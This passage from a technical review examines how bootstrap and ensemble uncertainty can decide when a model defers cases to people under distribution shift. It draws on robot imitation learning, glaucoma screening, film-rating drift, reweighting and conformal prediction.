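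More data of the same kind doesn't solve this. In *Calibrated inference*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022) derive δ² = 1 + (n/m)v, where m is the number of regions and v is the variance of their random weights relative to the squared mean. The variance of the average is therefore proportional to 1/n + v/m, and only the first term shrinks as n grows. *Summary-powered prediction under distribution shift* (2026) also separates sampling uncertainty, of order 1/n, from distributional uncertainty, of order 1/m. With m = 1,000 and v = 1, the bootstrap standard deviation is too small by a factor of 1.4 for 1,000 examples and by a factor of 10 for 100,000.

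This model of shift fits the reply about ranking. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, show that such perturbations also change the relation between input and outcome. If a group makes up a share s of the population and its outcomes have variance V, the change in its average outcome has a variance proportional to V/s. The average for a group with 1% of patients would typically shift about seven times as far as that for a group with 50% and equally variable outcomes. The bootstrap variance of a group's average is V/(ns), where n is the sample size, so it is also proportional to V/s.

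For a model that estimates a rate for each group, the bootstrap spread is therefore too small by the same factor δ in every group. A percentile threshold still works, as it does when training examples are evenly dependent, but an absolute threshold works only if the developer first multiplies the spread by δ.

One of the two ways to estimate δ is to compare the training data with known facts about the population of interest. Suppose 3,600 training patients have an average age of 61.0 with a standard deviation of 12, while the average in the screening population is 60.4. Sampling alone would typically produce a difference of 0.2 years. The actual difference of 0.6 years is three times as large, so the estimate of δ² is 3², or 9. An estimate from one characteristic is very noisy, so Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann average over several.

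The other way is to compare models that use different inputs or different subgroups but should give the same answer in the intended population. If they differ by more than sampling can explain, the data probably come from a perturbed distribution. The models must not be too similar, because near-copies agree whether or not the data are perturbed. If the models would disagree even in the intended population, the estimate of δ will generally be too large, which causes unnecessary deferral. Bootstrap replicates of a single model can't replace this comparison, because resampling produces only sampling variation.

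Both methods assume that shifts are random and affect all kinds of input alike. A single factor δ therefore can't describe the effect of a new camera, which changes every photograph in the same direction, or of a new guideline, which changes the labels of particular photographs.

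## Experiments on deferral with shifted data

A direct test of a bootstrap trigger under distribution shift would train replicates on resampled data, send the cases where the replicates disagree to a person, and take its test cases from a different distribution than the training data. Cooper and colleagues did the first two, but their test cases came from the same datasets as their training cases. Many experiments with shifted data instead use deep ensembles, whose networks differ only in their random seeds. The closest experiment to a direct test comes from robotics.

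### Robots that call for help

A robot can learn a task by imitation, where a person demonstrates the task and the developer trains a policy to do what the person did. The policy here is a neural network that chooses an action in each state. When small errors move the robot's arm off the demonstrated path, it reaches positions that no demonstration contains, so the robot's own mistakes produce a covariate shift.

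A method called DAgger deals with this by having an expert label the states that the robot actually reaches and retraining the policy on them. Labelling every state takes a lot of expert time, so some versions let the robot decide when to ask, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) calls robot-gated requests. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) introduced requests based on disagreement within an ensemble of policies. Building on it, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, used a true bootstrap:

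1. Record 30 demonstrations of the task, which give 2,687 pairs of a state and the person's action.
2. Draw five bootstrap resamples of these pairs and train a network on each.
3. In each new state, compute the variance of the five proposed actions for each component of the action, such as vertical movement, and average over the components.
4. Call a person if the result is above the 99th percentile of its values in states the robot has already visited.

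The main task was to pick up a ring in a simulator and thread it over a cylinder. Hoque and colleagues built a second trigger, which called a person when a separate network estimated that the robot was unlikely to finish the task. They trained one robot with each trigger alone and one with both, adding the person's corrections to the training data along the way. They then ran each robot 100 times without help and 20 times with help available. LazyDAgger, an earlier method, instead asks for help when a classifier predicts that the person would act differently.

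| Reason for calling a person | Successes without help | Successes with help | Calls in the 20 runs with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap disagreement | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 | 30 |
| Low estimated chance of success | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 | 12 |
| Either of these | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 27 |
| Predicted difference from the person (LazyDAgger) | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 | 30 |

Calling a person when the bootstrap models disagreed raised the success rate from 49% to 90%. LazyDAgger made the same number of calls with a robot that was about equally good on its own, but reached only 55%. This suggests that the bootstrap trigger called at better moments. However, the 90% comes from 18 successes in 20 runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The robot that used its estimated chance of success to decide when to call made less than half as many calls, so its lower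 success rate doesn't show that its calls were worse.

The two triggers together did best because they detect different problems. If the ring is wedged against the side of the cylinder, the position may be familiar and the five networks may agree on an action, but the action is likely to fail. In the harder task of stacking one block on another, robots that had help available during training succeeded in 59% of attempts with the bootstrap trigger alone, 33% with the other trigger alone and 93% with both. The researchers also trained a real surgical robot to route a cable around pegs from camera images. With both triggers, it succeeded in 12 of 15 runs without help and in all 15 with help, but they didn't test the triggers separately on this task.

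The bootstrap in these experiments resamples single steps, although the roughly 90 steps of one demonstration are closely related, so its spread is too small. This probably did little harm, because a percentile threshold can compensate. But Hoque and colleagues kept updating the percentile during training. That held calls near the intended 1% of steps, and it would also make the trigger slow to respond if the whole environment became unfamiliar.

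They also imposed no shift of their own. The ring and cylinder were the same in training and testing, so the results concern unfamiliar positions, not a new camera or a new task definition.

In *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024) changed a robot's task partway through a simulated experiment. The robot first learned from 10 demonstrations to carry a cup to a goal, and the expert later began to prefer a different goal. An ensemble of three policies called the expert when the policies' actions varied a lot and a classifier also predicted that the expert would act differently from the robot. The expert also stepped in at random about 20% of the time. After the change, the expert's share of the steps rose to only about 30% with the ensemble, compared with about 60% with the researchers' own method.

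That method puts an interval around the robot's proposed action and widens it whenever the expert's action falls outside, so it learns from corrections during the run. The ensemble's spread depends only on old demonstrations. Just after the change, intervals of three standard deviations around the ensemble's prediction missed the expert's action up to 100% of the time, compared with at most 40% for the adaptive intervals. When Zhao and colleagues moved the robot's starting position instead, the two methods led to similar amounts of expert help.

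This fits the proof that a trigger based on inputs can't respond to pure concept shift. The cup's position carries no information about the expert's new preference, whether or not the three policies come from bootstrap resamples. The ensemble's small increase in calls may have come from the expert's corrections, which moved the cup towards the new goal and into positions missing from the demonstrations.

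Disagreement also misses many failures in newer robot models. *RESETTLE* (2026) sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of disagreement on the training data and requires two high scores in a row before handing control to an automatic recovery routine, not a person. With SmolVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, disagreement was clearly related to failure, but the trigger fired in only 24% of failed runs, compared with 8% of successful ones.

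Handing control to a person also produces training data, and the timing affects how useful that data is. *TimelyDAgger* (2026) had an expert take over at six fixed points while a robot tried to open a drawer, then fine-tuned copies of one policy on the resulting corrections. Success afterwards was 42% when the expert had taken over immediately and 78% when the expert had waited until step 80. A trigger that hands over control as early as possible could therefore prevent failures now but produce less useful data for learning to recover from them.

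### Watching a batch or judging one case

A bootstrap can also be used to monitor the whole system. Labels often arrive months after deployment or never, so the developer often can't measure whether accuracy has fallen. In *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap*, Mougan and Nielsen use bootstrap prediction intervals as a substitute. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome, so its width reflects noise in the outcome as well as the instability of the model. If the intervals widen after deployment, the model may have become less accurate. They also use SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its inputs, to find which inputs account for the widening.

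Checking the inputs directly takes less computation than a bootstrap. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, measures how far the distribution of a variable has moved. It doesn't use the model or require replicates, so a developer should try it before running a bootstrap.

A bootstrap alarm that averages the spread over a batch of cases is much easier to get right than a decision about one case. Suppose the bootstrap spread for a clinic's photographs is roughly normal, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A change in the photographs then raises every spread by 0.02. A trigger set to defer 5% of cases now defers 11%, and the AI still decides the other 89%. The average spread over 50 cases has a standard deviation of only 0.007, so the same change shifts it by nearly three standard deviations. An alarm set to go off for 5% of ordinary batches would go off for about 88% of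 the changed ones.

The alarm signals that something has changed, but it doesn't identify the photographs that the model gets wrong, so someone still has to decide what to do with the 50 patients. It also misses isolated problems. If one photograph in an ordinary batch has a spread of 0.40, the batch average rises by 0.006, less than one standard deviation, whereas a deferral trigger would pick out that photograph. Mougan and Nielsen's work is therefore relevant to the alarm, but it doesn't show that bootstrap spread selects the right cases to hand to a person.

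### Eye photographs with noise, blur and a new camera

The most detailed comparison of deferral methods on shifted medical images uses no bootstrap. Wundram and Baumgartner, in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, took the 101,442 glaucoma photographs described earlier, trained on 70% of them and tested on 10%, which is about 300 eyes with glaucoma and 9,800 without. They compared five scores:

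- **Single network:** how close its output probability is to 0.5.
- **Deep ensemble:** ten networks with different random seeds.
- **Dropout:** ten passes through one network.
- **SWAG:** ten networks drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the weights that training passed through.
- **Bayesian neural network:** ten networks drawn from a learned distribution over the weights.

For all but the single network, the score was the variance of the ten predicted probabilities.

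They also tested two learned methods. One trains a classifier with an extra "defer" output, as Mozannar and Sontag proposed. The other trains an ensemble first, then gives its predictions and entropies to a small second network that either picks a label or defers. Both worked at low deferral rates, but one got worse beyond about 15% deferral and the other beyond about 40%.

The two-stage method had learned to defer mainly the eyes with glaucoma, whether or not the classifier would have misclassified them. The second network learned this shortcut even though its inputs included the ensemble's uncertainty, so other deferral rules trained on bootstrap spread could learn a similar one.

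On the original photographs, balanced accuracy on the accepted photographs rose as more were deferred, as it should, for the single network, SWAG and the Bayesian network. With dropout it fell. Wundram and Baumgartner then added five levels of blur or random noise to the test photographs. Blur changed little for most methods. With noise, the two-stage method lost accuracy at every deferral rate, which means it sent doctors photographs it would have got right and kept ones it got wrong. Accuracy still rose with deferral only for SWAG and the Bayesian network.

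The deep ensemble is therefore among the methods whose deferral became unreliable with noise, even though it had been the best classifier on the original photographs by one common measure. On those photographs, it gave a randomly chosen eye with glaucoma a higher probability of the disease than a randomly chosen healthy eye 85% of the time.

Thresholds were also hard to set in practice because most scores lay very close to zero. The researchers lowered each threshold in 200 steps, and some steps took the system from deferring a modest share of photographs to deferring all of them. For the Bayesian network, useful thresholds differed only in the fourth or fifth decimal place. Such a threshold is easy to find by choosing a percentile of held-out scores, but it still isn't stable. If nearly all scores lie between 0.00001 and 0.00005, noise that adds 0.00005 to each of them will send every photograph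 to a doctor.

Noise and blur are artificial, and Wundram and Baumgartner found that the training set already contained most natural defects. They therefore also tested on Chákṣu, a collection of photographs taken with a camera that wasn't used for the training set.

| Method | Glaucoma found, original cameras | Healthy eyes right, original cameras | Glaucoma found, new camera | Healthy eyes right, new camera |
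|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 49.4% | 97.6% | 4.2% | 97.4% |
| Single network | 53.2% | 93.8% | 4.2% | 84.6% |
| SWAG | 70.5% | 84.8% | 70.8% | 21.4% |
| Bayesian network | 39.0% | 95.8% | 16.7% | 91.5% |
| Dropout | 64.6% | 88.5% | 29.2% | 81.2% |
| Learned, one stage | 64.3% | 85.0% | 58.3% | 51.3% |
| Learned, two stages | 44.2% | 98.1% | 0% | 99.1% |

Every method was nearly useless on images from the new camera. The published rates are consistent with a test set of 24 eyes with glaucoma and 117 without. If those counts are right, the deep ensemble detected only one of the 24. SWAG, which had been the most robust to noise, classified most healthy eyes as diseased.

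Wundram and Baumgartner didn't test deferral on these photographs, because no classifier was good enough for the results to mean much. That is reasonable for comparing methods at a given deferral rate, but a hospital that has just installed such a camera would want to know whether the spread rises enough to send nearly every case to a doctor. The ensemble labelled almost every eye healthy. The experiment doesn't show whether its ten networks agreed closely on those labels, but if they did, a trigger with a fixed threshold would have accepted nearly all of the mistakes.

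### Why ensembles became the usual choice

Deep ensembles owe much of their good reputation under distribution shift to a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) summarizes the benchmark as showing that methods which look reasonable on familiar data can fail badly when the data change, and that ensembles are often among the most robust. Ensembles may still fail seriously, even if they are more robust than the alternatives.

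Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) report one such failure in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*. They trained networks to predict properties of indoor scenes, such as the direction each surface faces, and then distorted the images. As distortion increased, the predictions got visibly worse, but the disagreement within a deep ensemble did not grow to match. Uncertainty tracked error much better after they trained the networks further to report high uncertainty on images with strong blur and noise. This also worked for kinds of distortion the networks had not been trained on. The extra training gives the networks information about distorted images that they can't get from new seeds or resamples of clean images.

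Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement itself is what makes ensembles useful under shift. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability. With this measure,

uncertainty of the average = variance among networks + average uncertainty of the single networks.

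If four networks predict disease probabilities of 0.05, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.85, their average prediction has an uncertainty of 0.495. Of this, 0.1825 is the variance between the networks' predictions, summed over both classes, and 0.3125 is the average uncertainty of the individual networks.

Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five seeds each. They compared the original test images with corrupted versions, with newly collected images and with images of the same classes from another source. Disagreement was higher on the shifted images. But among images with the same average single-network uncertainty, disagreement differed by at most a few percentage points between shifted and original images. So the networks disagreed more because each was less sure, and their disagreement added almost nothing to single-network uncertainty as a sign of shift.

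They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network. The two were about equally accurate, and their largest improvements over a single small network were on largely the same images. The relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on shifted data was also the same for ensembles as for single models. A developer with the compute for five networks should therefore also try one larger network and use its output probability to decide when to defer.

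The study doesn't settle whether spread is useless for deferral. Abe and colleagues didn't test which images the networks got wrong at a fixed deferral rate, and two images with the same average uncertainty can have quite different spreads. Later results with seed ensembles are mixed. In the glaucoma experiment, the single network's probability was a sound score on the original photographs, but neither it nor the ensemble's variance was reliable under noise. On film ratings that drift over time, an ensemble did much better than the alternatives.

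### Film ratings that drift over time

Doku starts from the condition that accuracy on the cases a system accepts should rise as it keeps only the more confident ones. By the "confidence gate theorem", this accuracy never falls as the confidence threshold rises if and only if no band of confidence scores has higher accuracy than all the cases above it combined.

Accuracy on the cases above a low threshold is a weighted average of accuracy on the cases above a higher threshold and accuracy on the cases between the two. Moving from the low threshold to the higher one therefore raises or maintains accuracy exactly when accuracy on the cases between them is no higher than accuracy on the cases that remain.

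Suppose a model is right on 90% of 600 high-confidence cases, 95% of 200 medium-confidence cases and 60% of 200 low-confidence cases. Its overall accuracy is 85%. Deferring the low group raises accuracy on the remaining cases to 91%, but deferring the medium group too lowers it to 90% and doubles the work for people. As Doku acknowledges, the theorem nearly restates what a good score should do, but it gives developers a concrete check. They can sort held-out cases into bands by score and look for a band that is more accurate than everything above it.

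Doku claims that such inversions depend on why the model is uncertain. A score based on the amount of data should work when the model is uncertain because it has few data on a case, but it can mislead when the world has changed. For example, a user with hundreds of old ratings may have developed new tastes.

The test used MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings. A model predicted each rating from ten learned numbers for the user and ten for the film. For users who were new to the model, withholding the 25% of predictions about the least-rated films cut the typical error (the root mean squared error, in stars) from 1.057 to 1.012, and the error fell at every step. Doku then trained on earlier ratings and tested on 20,000 later ones:

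| Score for withholding predictions | Error, none withheld | Error, 10% withheld | Error, 25% withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.027 | 1.026 | 1.028 |
| Few past ratings | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.035 |
| Time since recent ratings, and their pace | 1.027 | 1.017 | 1.018 |
| Disagreement among five random seeds | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.001 |

Withholding predictions with little data helped at first, but at 25% the remaining predictions were worse than a random selection. Withholding by disagreement among seeds worked best, and the error fell at every step but one. That rise, about 0.001, may be chance, since random selection alone moved the error by up to 0.003.

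This is a natural shift, and the result supports using disagreement to decide which predictions to defer. The gain is modest, since giving up a quarter of the predictions reduced the error by about 2%. The result also doesn't show that the ensemble detected the drift. Doku's explanation is that disagreement marks predictions that are difficult for any reason, and these remain difficult after tastes change. An ensemble can therefore rank cases usefully under mild drift without identifying which users have changed their minds.

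Doku also tried to repair the score based on past ratings by resetting its threshold on recent data. He split the later ratings into four blocks of 5,000 and calibrated each block after the first on the one before it. At 15% withheld, the average error was 1.032 with the resets and 1.028 without. Nearly all of that difference comes from the first block, which had no earlier block for calibration. Over the other three, resetting the threshold made practically no difference. The problem was the order in which the score ranked the cases, which moving a threshold doesn't change. The experiment didn't reset a threshold on ensemble disagreement, which ranked the cases much better.

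As Doku notes, the evidence on drift comes mainly from this one dataset. In the paper's other tests, on online shopping and hospital records, accuracy rose steadily with confidence, but those tests didn't involve a comparable change over time.

### From random seeds to bootstrap replicates

Among these researchers, only Hoque and colleagues called in a person when true bootstrap replicates disagreed, and the shift they studied came from the robot's own actions. The evidence on deferral with a new camera, a new hospital or a change in patients comes from seed ensembles, and how far it applies to the bootstrap depends on the model.

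The glaucoma result probably applies to bootstrap ensembles of large neural networks too. In Jain and Bates's four tasks, random seeds contributed more to the bootstrap spread than resampling did. If the ten glaucoma networks had also trained on different resamples, most of their disagreement would probably still have come from the seeds, and I would expect noise to upset their ranking too. This is uncertain mainly because Jain and Bates didn't measure the two contributions on shifted inputs. Resampling could matter more there, and might do so for photographs that resemble only a handful of training examples.

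The seed results barely apply to logistic regression and other models that have a single best fit, because changing the seed doesn't change the model. For these models, the worked examples of extrapolation are a better guide than any experiment on deep ensembles.

A more decisive experiment would take fairly little computation. Someone could train the same network ten times with new seeds and ten times with new seeds and resampled patients, then set each trigger to defer 15% of held-out photographs from the old cameras. They could then test on photographs from a new camera that lowers accuracy without destroying it, and compare how many photographs each trigger defers and how often the model is wrong on the rest. The comparison should also include a single network's output probability, which did as well as the ensemble in several of the experiments above with a tenth of the computation.

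## Running the trigger after deployment

No experiment has yet shown how well a bootstrap trigger works with a new camera or a new group of patients, so clinics that use the trigger have to keep checking it. Several procedures can compensate for what the bootstrap spread doesn't capture. Most depend on an assumption about what has changed, and testing that assumption usually requires new labels.

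### Reweighting for a new mix of patients

When group B grows from 10% of a clinic's patients to 50%, the training set still contains both groups, but in the wrong proportions. The developer can reuse the weights that corrected the error rate on held-out cases, 0.56 for group A and 5 for group B, to set a new threshold and to retrain the model for the clinic's current mix of patients.

Reweighting makes every estimate noisier. For 1,000 examples, the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to 2,778, so the effective sample size is 1,000²/2,778 = 360. It drops this far because the 100 photographs from group B carry half of the total weight.

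When using the weights in a bootstrap, it is safer to draw examples with equal probability, as usual, and multiply each one's loss by its weight. Each resample of 1,000 then has about 100 photographs from group B, and the spread reflects how few there are. Drawing examples in proportion to their weights gives every replicate the new mix of patients, but it distorts the spread. Each resample then contains about 500 photographs from group B, all copies of the same 100 originals. For a model that estimates a separate rate for each group, the bootstrap variance for group B is that of 500 independent photographs, which is five times too small.

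If the developer doesn't know which groups have grown, a classifier can estimate the weights. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, train one to tell deployed inputs from training inputs. If it gives an input a probability p of being a deployed one, the weight is p/(1 − p). An input with p = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.25. This needs no labels from the clinic, but it assumes covariate shift. If the correct diagnosis for a given photograph has changed, reweighting can't correct the old labels.

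Reweighting also fails for inputs with no training examples. The weight is the new frequency divided by the old one, and the old frequency is zero. If every deployed photograph comes from a new camera, reweighting the old photographs can't make up for having none like the new ones. When Tibshirani and colleagues estimated weights with random forests, p, the estimated probability that an input came from the new data, was sometimes exactly 1. That makes the weight infinite, so they capped p at 0.99. The cap keeps the weights finite but doesn't supply the missing data. A developer should therefore check how well the classifier separates old photographs from new ones before using its weights. If the separation is almost perfect, the clinic probably needs labelled photographs from the new camera.

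Sometimes the developer expects the mix to change but can't say how. In *Decision Theoretic Bootstrapping*, Tavallali, Hamze Bajgiran and colleagues (2021) trained models on random subsets of the data, then weighted them so that their average did as well as possible on the held-out groups where it would do worst. They tested this on four regression datasets, using ten decision trees each time. On bicycle rentals, with each tree trained on 0.5% of the training data, the squared error in the worst group fell from 19.4 to 12.0, while the overall error rose from 1.47 to 1.66. When each tree had half the data, the weights made almost no difference, so a well-trained screening network would probably gain little.

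### Correcting for a new disease rate

If disease has become more common but each class looks the same as before, the developer can estimate the new disease rate from unlabelled photographs. Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018), in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*, use a method for this that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002:

1. Start with the model's calibrated disease probabilities for a batch of deployed photographs.
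2. Take their average as the new estimate of the disease rate.
3. Multiply each photograph's original odds of disease by the new overall odds divided by the overall odds in training.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

In the earlier example, 10% of eyes in the training data were diseased, and the share of photographs showing a certain spot rose from 15% to 25%. The estimate of the new disease rate is 13.5% after one round, 17.0% after two, and 29% after ten. It settles at 30%, the correct rate under label shift. The developer then multiplies every replicate's odds by the same factor, 3.86, and recomputes the scores.

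The calculation gives 30% regardless of what caused the extra spots. If the clinic is seeing more people with spots, the true rate is 13.5%, and the correction makes the predictions worse. With a batch of 1,000 photographs, the estimate also has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, even if the developer knows exactly how common the spot is in each class.

The threshold needs correcting too. Shrikumar and colleagues simulated label shift and found that adjusting the probabilities tended to improve several rules for declining to answer. A notable exception was a rule whose thresholds came from a search on the old validation data, because those thresholds may not suit the new class frequencies. If a clinic's disease rate has gone from 10% to 30%, the developer can choose a new threshold by weighting the diseased eyes in the held-out data by 30/10 = 3 and the healthy ones by 70/90 =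 0.78.

### A separate signal for unfamiliar photographs

Since the bootstrap spread may be small for photographs unlike any in the training set, the system should also measure how unfamiliar each photograph is. The developer can use the outputs of the network's earlier layers to compute a photograph's distance to, for example, the tenth-nearest training photograph, or to estimate how densely the training photographs cluster around it. The system defers a case if the spread is high or the photograph is unfamiliar by this measure. If each rule alone would defer 5% of held-out cases, the two together would defer between 5% and 10%.

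This second rule would catch the distant input on which the logistic regression's replicates agreed almost perfectly. It can't respond to concept shift, since it also depends only on the photograph. It can miss a new camera if the earlier layers discard whatever distinguishes the new photographs. A low density doesn't show that the model is wrong, because some models extrapolate well.

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that a system should change its whole deferral policy according to epistemic uncertainty. On familiar cases, it can use learned deferral, which estimates whether the model or a particular reviewer is more likely to be right, but those estimates are unreliable on unfamiliar cases. Pearson's (2024) master's thesis of the same title describes two versions of this idea.

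The density version multiplies the model's log-odds by a familiarity score between 0 and 1. A probability of 0.90 stays at 0.90 when the score is 1 and falls to 0.55 when the score is 0.1. The estimate of each reviewer's accuracy moves towards that reviewer's past average instead of 0.5, since people can still use their general knowledge on an unfamiliar case. In the cut-off version, a case that lies in a sparse region of the training data for every class must go to a person, normally the available reviewer with the best record.

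Pearson tested both on a synthetic dataset of a million bank account applications, about 1% of them fraudulent. A first model flagged about 29,000 applications as suspicious, and the systems divided these between a classifier and up to five simulated reviewers. To imitate distribution shift, Pearson added random noise to 20% of the flagged applications in the last month. The table shows the cost of wrong decisions per 100 applications when five reviewers handled 40% of them, counting a missed fraud as 1 and a false alarm as 0.056.

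| Noise | Cut-off version | Density version | Learned deferral alone | Deferral of unfamiliar cases alone | Random deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

With high noise, the cut-off version cost 18% less than learned deferral alone. The classifier was no better than chance on the noisiest applications, and the density score hardly changed that, so the reduction came from sending those applications to people. The cut-off version did better with high noise than with low noise, probably because heavily altered applications are easier to recognise, but a real change may be subtler. The simulated reviewers were also designed to do better than the classifier on the test data, which favours any method that sends them the right cases.

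The density version did slightly worse on ordinary applications. It gave low familiarity scores to some that were merely unusual, and the average gap between the classifier's predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Pearson didn't combine either version with bootstrap spread, so the experiment supports checking for unfamiliar cases but doesn't show how much this would improve a bootstrap trigger.

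### Thresholds with a stated error rate

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, sets a threshold from held-out cases and guarantees how often new cases will fall on the wrong side of it. The guarantee requires the held-out cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent and identically distributed (iid) data are always exchangeable.

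The proof ranks a model's errors on 99 held-out cases and one new case by size. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. An interval that extends that far on either side of the prediction therefore contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is.

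The same counting can set the threshold of a bootstrap trigger. In the earlier example, the model got 240 of a hospital's 2,000 held-out photographs wrong. The developer lists the spreads of those 240 from lowest to highest and defers every new photograph whose spread is at least as high as the 80th. A new photograph that the trigger accepts and the model gets wrong would rank among the 80 errors with the lowest spread in a set of 2,001 photographs. The chance of that is at most 80/2,001, or 4%. The trigger accepts about 80% of photographs at this threshold, so the error rate among accepted cases is about 5%.

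The guarantee would hold even if the score were random. But with an overall error rate of 12%, a random score would let the model decide only a third of the photographs before its errors on them reached 4% of all cases. A better score lets the model decide more cases within the same 4% limit. That limit is also an average over all patients, so the rate can be much higher in a small group.

In regression, conformal prediction can widen bootstrap intervals that are too narrow. The developer divides each held-out error by the bootstrap spread for that case. If 90% of these ratios are below 4, a 90% interval should extend four spreads on either side of the prediction. Multiplying every spread by the same number doesn't change their order, so a case where all the replicates make the same error can still have one of the narrowest intervals.

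Conformal prediction can also apply to the decision to defer. *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction* replaces a yes-or-no deferral rule with one that can also leave both options open, so people can see when the rule itself is unreliable.

### Conformal prediction when the data change

A distribution shift breaks the exchangeability that the conformal guarantee relies on. In Pearson's experiment, the conformal predictions fell below their stated accuracy once the data were noisy. For covariate shift with known weights, Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee by weighting each held-out error by how frequent its inputs are in the new data relative to the old. They assign the new case's weight to an infinite error. If the held-out weights add up to 1,000 and the new case's weight is above 111, its share of the total exceeds 10%, and the 90% interval becomes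 infinitely wide. The system should then defer, because the held-out data contain too few similar cases.

In a test on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with 5,000 random splits of the data, ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the outcome 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% with one. Weighting raised the figure under the shift to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. It also made results vary more between splits, by about as much as expected from the smaller effective sample size.

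These data had only five inputs, and weights are much harder to estimate for whole photographs. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest using a simpler variable if it accounts for the change. If a clinic's photographs differ only because its patients are now older, the developer can compute the weights from age alone. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies the same approach to label shift, with weights that depend on the class.

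Often nobody knows the weights, but recent cases are more relevant than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, let the developer fix weights in advance, for example by multiplying a case's weight by 0.99 for every case that has arrived since. They prove a limit on how much interval coverage a shift can then cost. For independent cases, the loss is at most

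2 × Σ (share of the total weight on case i) × (distance between case i's distribution and the new case's).

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If it grows by 0.0001 with each case, interval coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points with 1,000 equally weighted cases, but by at most 2 points with the 0.99 weights. However, the threshold then depends on the equivalent of only about 200 recent cases. If no shift has occurred, the weights don't weaken the guarantee.

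This method takes time to recover from a sudden change. Once the clinic has labelled 100 photographs from a new camera, the old ones still carry 37% of the weight, and after 300 they carry 5%. The method therefore needs a steady supply of recent labels, as does the approach of Gibbs and Candès (2021). Barber and colleagues describe that approach as raising or lowering the target according to how often recent intervals have contained the outcome.

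Xu and Xie (2021) combine conformal prediction with a bootstrap ensemble for time series:

1. Train B replicates on resamples of the series.
2. For each training observation, average the predictions of the replicates that didn't train on it, and record the error. With 30 replicates, about 11 are available for each observation.
3. Use a high percentile of these errors to set the interval around the next prediction.
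4. When the outcome arrives, add its error to the list and drop the oldest.

This method uses all the data for training and adapts without retraining. Leaving some replicates out of each observation's average takes the place of a held-out set. But the interval's width comes from recent errors, so at any moment it is the same for every case and can't be used to choose which ones to defer. Dividing each error by the bootstrap spread, as above, would make the width vary between cases. Barber and colleagues point out that time-series methods of this kind need their own conditions, such as weak dependence between distant observations.

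### Auditing the cases that the model decides

If only the correct labels change, every score and weight computed from the photographs stays the same. The clinic can detect this change by having a doctor label a random sample of accepted cases. If 300 audited decisions contain no errors, the error rate among accepted cases is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a 1% error rate would produce 300 correct decisions in a row only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). If the sample contains three errors, the upper limit is about 2.6%.

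Audits take time to detect a change. Consider a clinic that receives 400 photographs a day and has time to read 50 deferred cases and audit 10 accepted ones. The model is normally wrong on 5% of accepted cases, and a new guideline raises this to 15%. If the clinic raises an alarm when it finds at least 10 errors in 100 audits, it has a 94% chance of detecting the change after ten days. By then the model has made about 350 extra wrong decisions. When nothing has changed, checking every ten days leads to about one false alarm a year.

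The doctor's mistakes limit what an audit can measure. If she is wrong on 5% of photographs, even a perfect model will seem to be wrong on 5%. She should read each photograph without seeing the model's label, and a second doctor or a better test should settle any disagreement. If she and the model make the same mistake, the audit will still count the model's label as correct.

Simple random audits also find few cases of rare diseases. If 1% of accepted eyes are diseased, a random sample of 300 will include about three diseased eyes, too few to estimate how often the model misses disease. The clinic can audit photographs with a higher estimated probability of disease more often, as long as every accepted photograph has some chance of selection and the clinic corrects for the unequal chances when it computes the error rate.

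### Retraining on the cases that people saw

A clinic will want to retrain the model on its doctors' labels, but those labels come mostly from cases the trigger deferred. Suppose the trigger defers 2,000 of 10,000 photographs and accepts the other 8,000, and that 30% of the deferred photographs and 5% of the accepted ones show disease. The overall disease rate is 10%, but an estimate from the deferred photographs alone is 30%, with a bootstrap standard deviation of 1 percentage point. Every resample is drawn from those same deferred photographs, so the replicates cluster closely around a rate three times too high.

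A model that uses the photographs is less vulnerable than this overall rate, because the trigger selects cases by a score that depends only on the photograph, so selection alone doesn't change how photographs relate to disease. But the clinic collects new labels only where the replicates disagreed. Where they agree and are wrong, as with the mild signs that a new guideline reclassified, retraining can't correct the mistake. Using the model's own decisions as training labels makes this worse, since the next replicates will agree even more.

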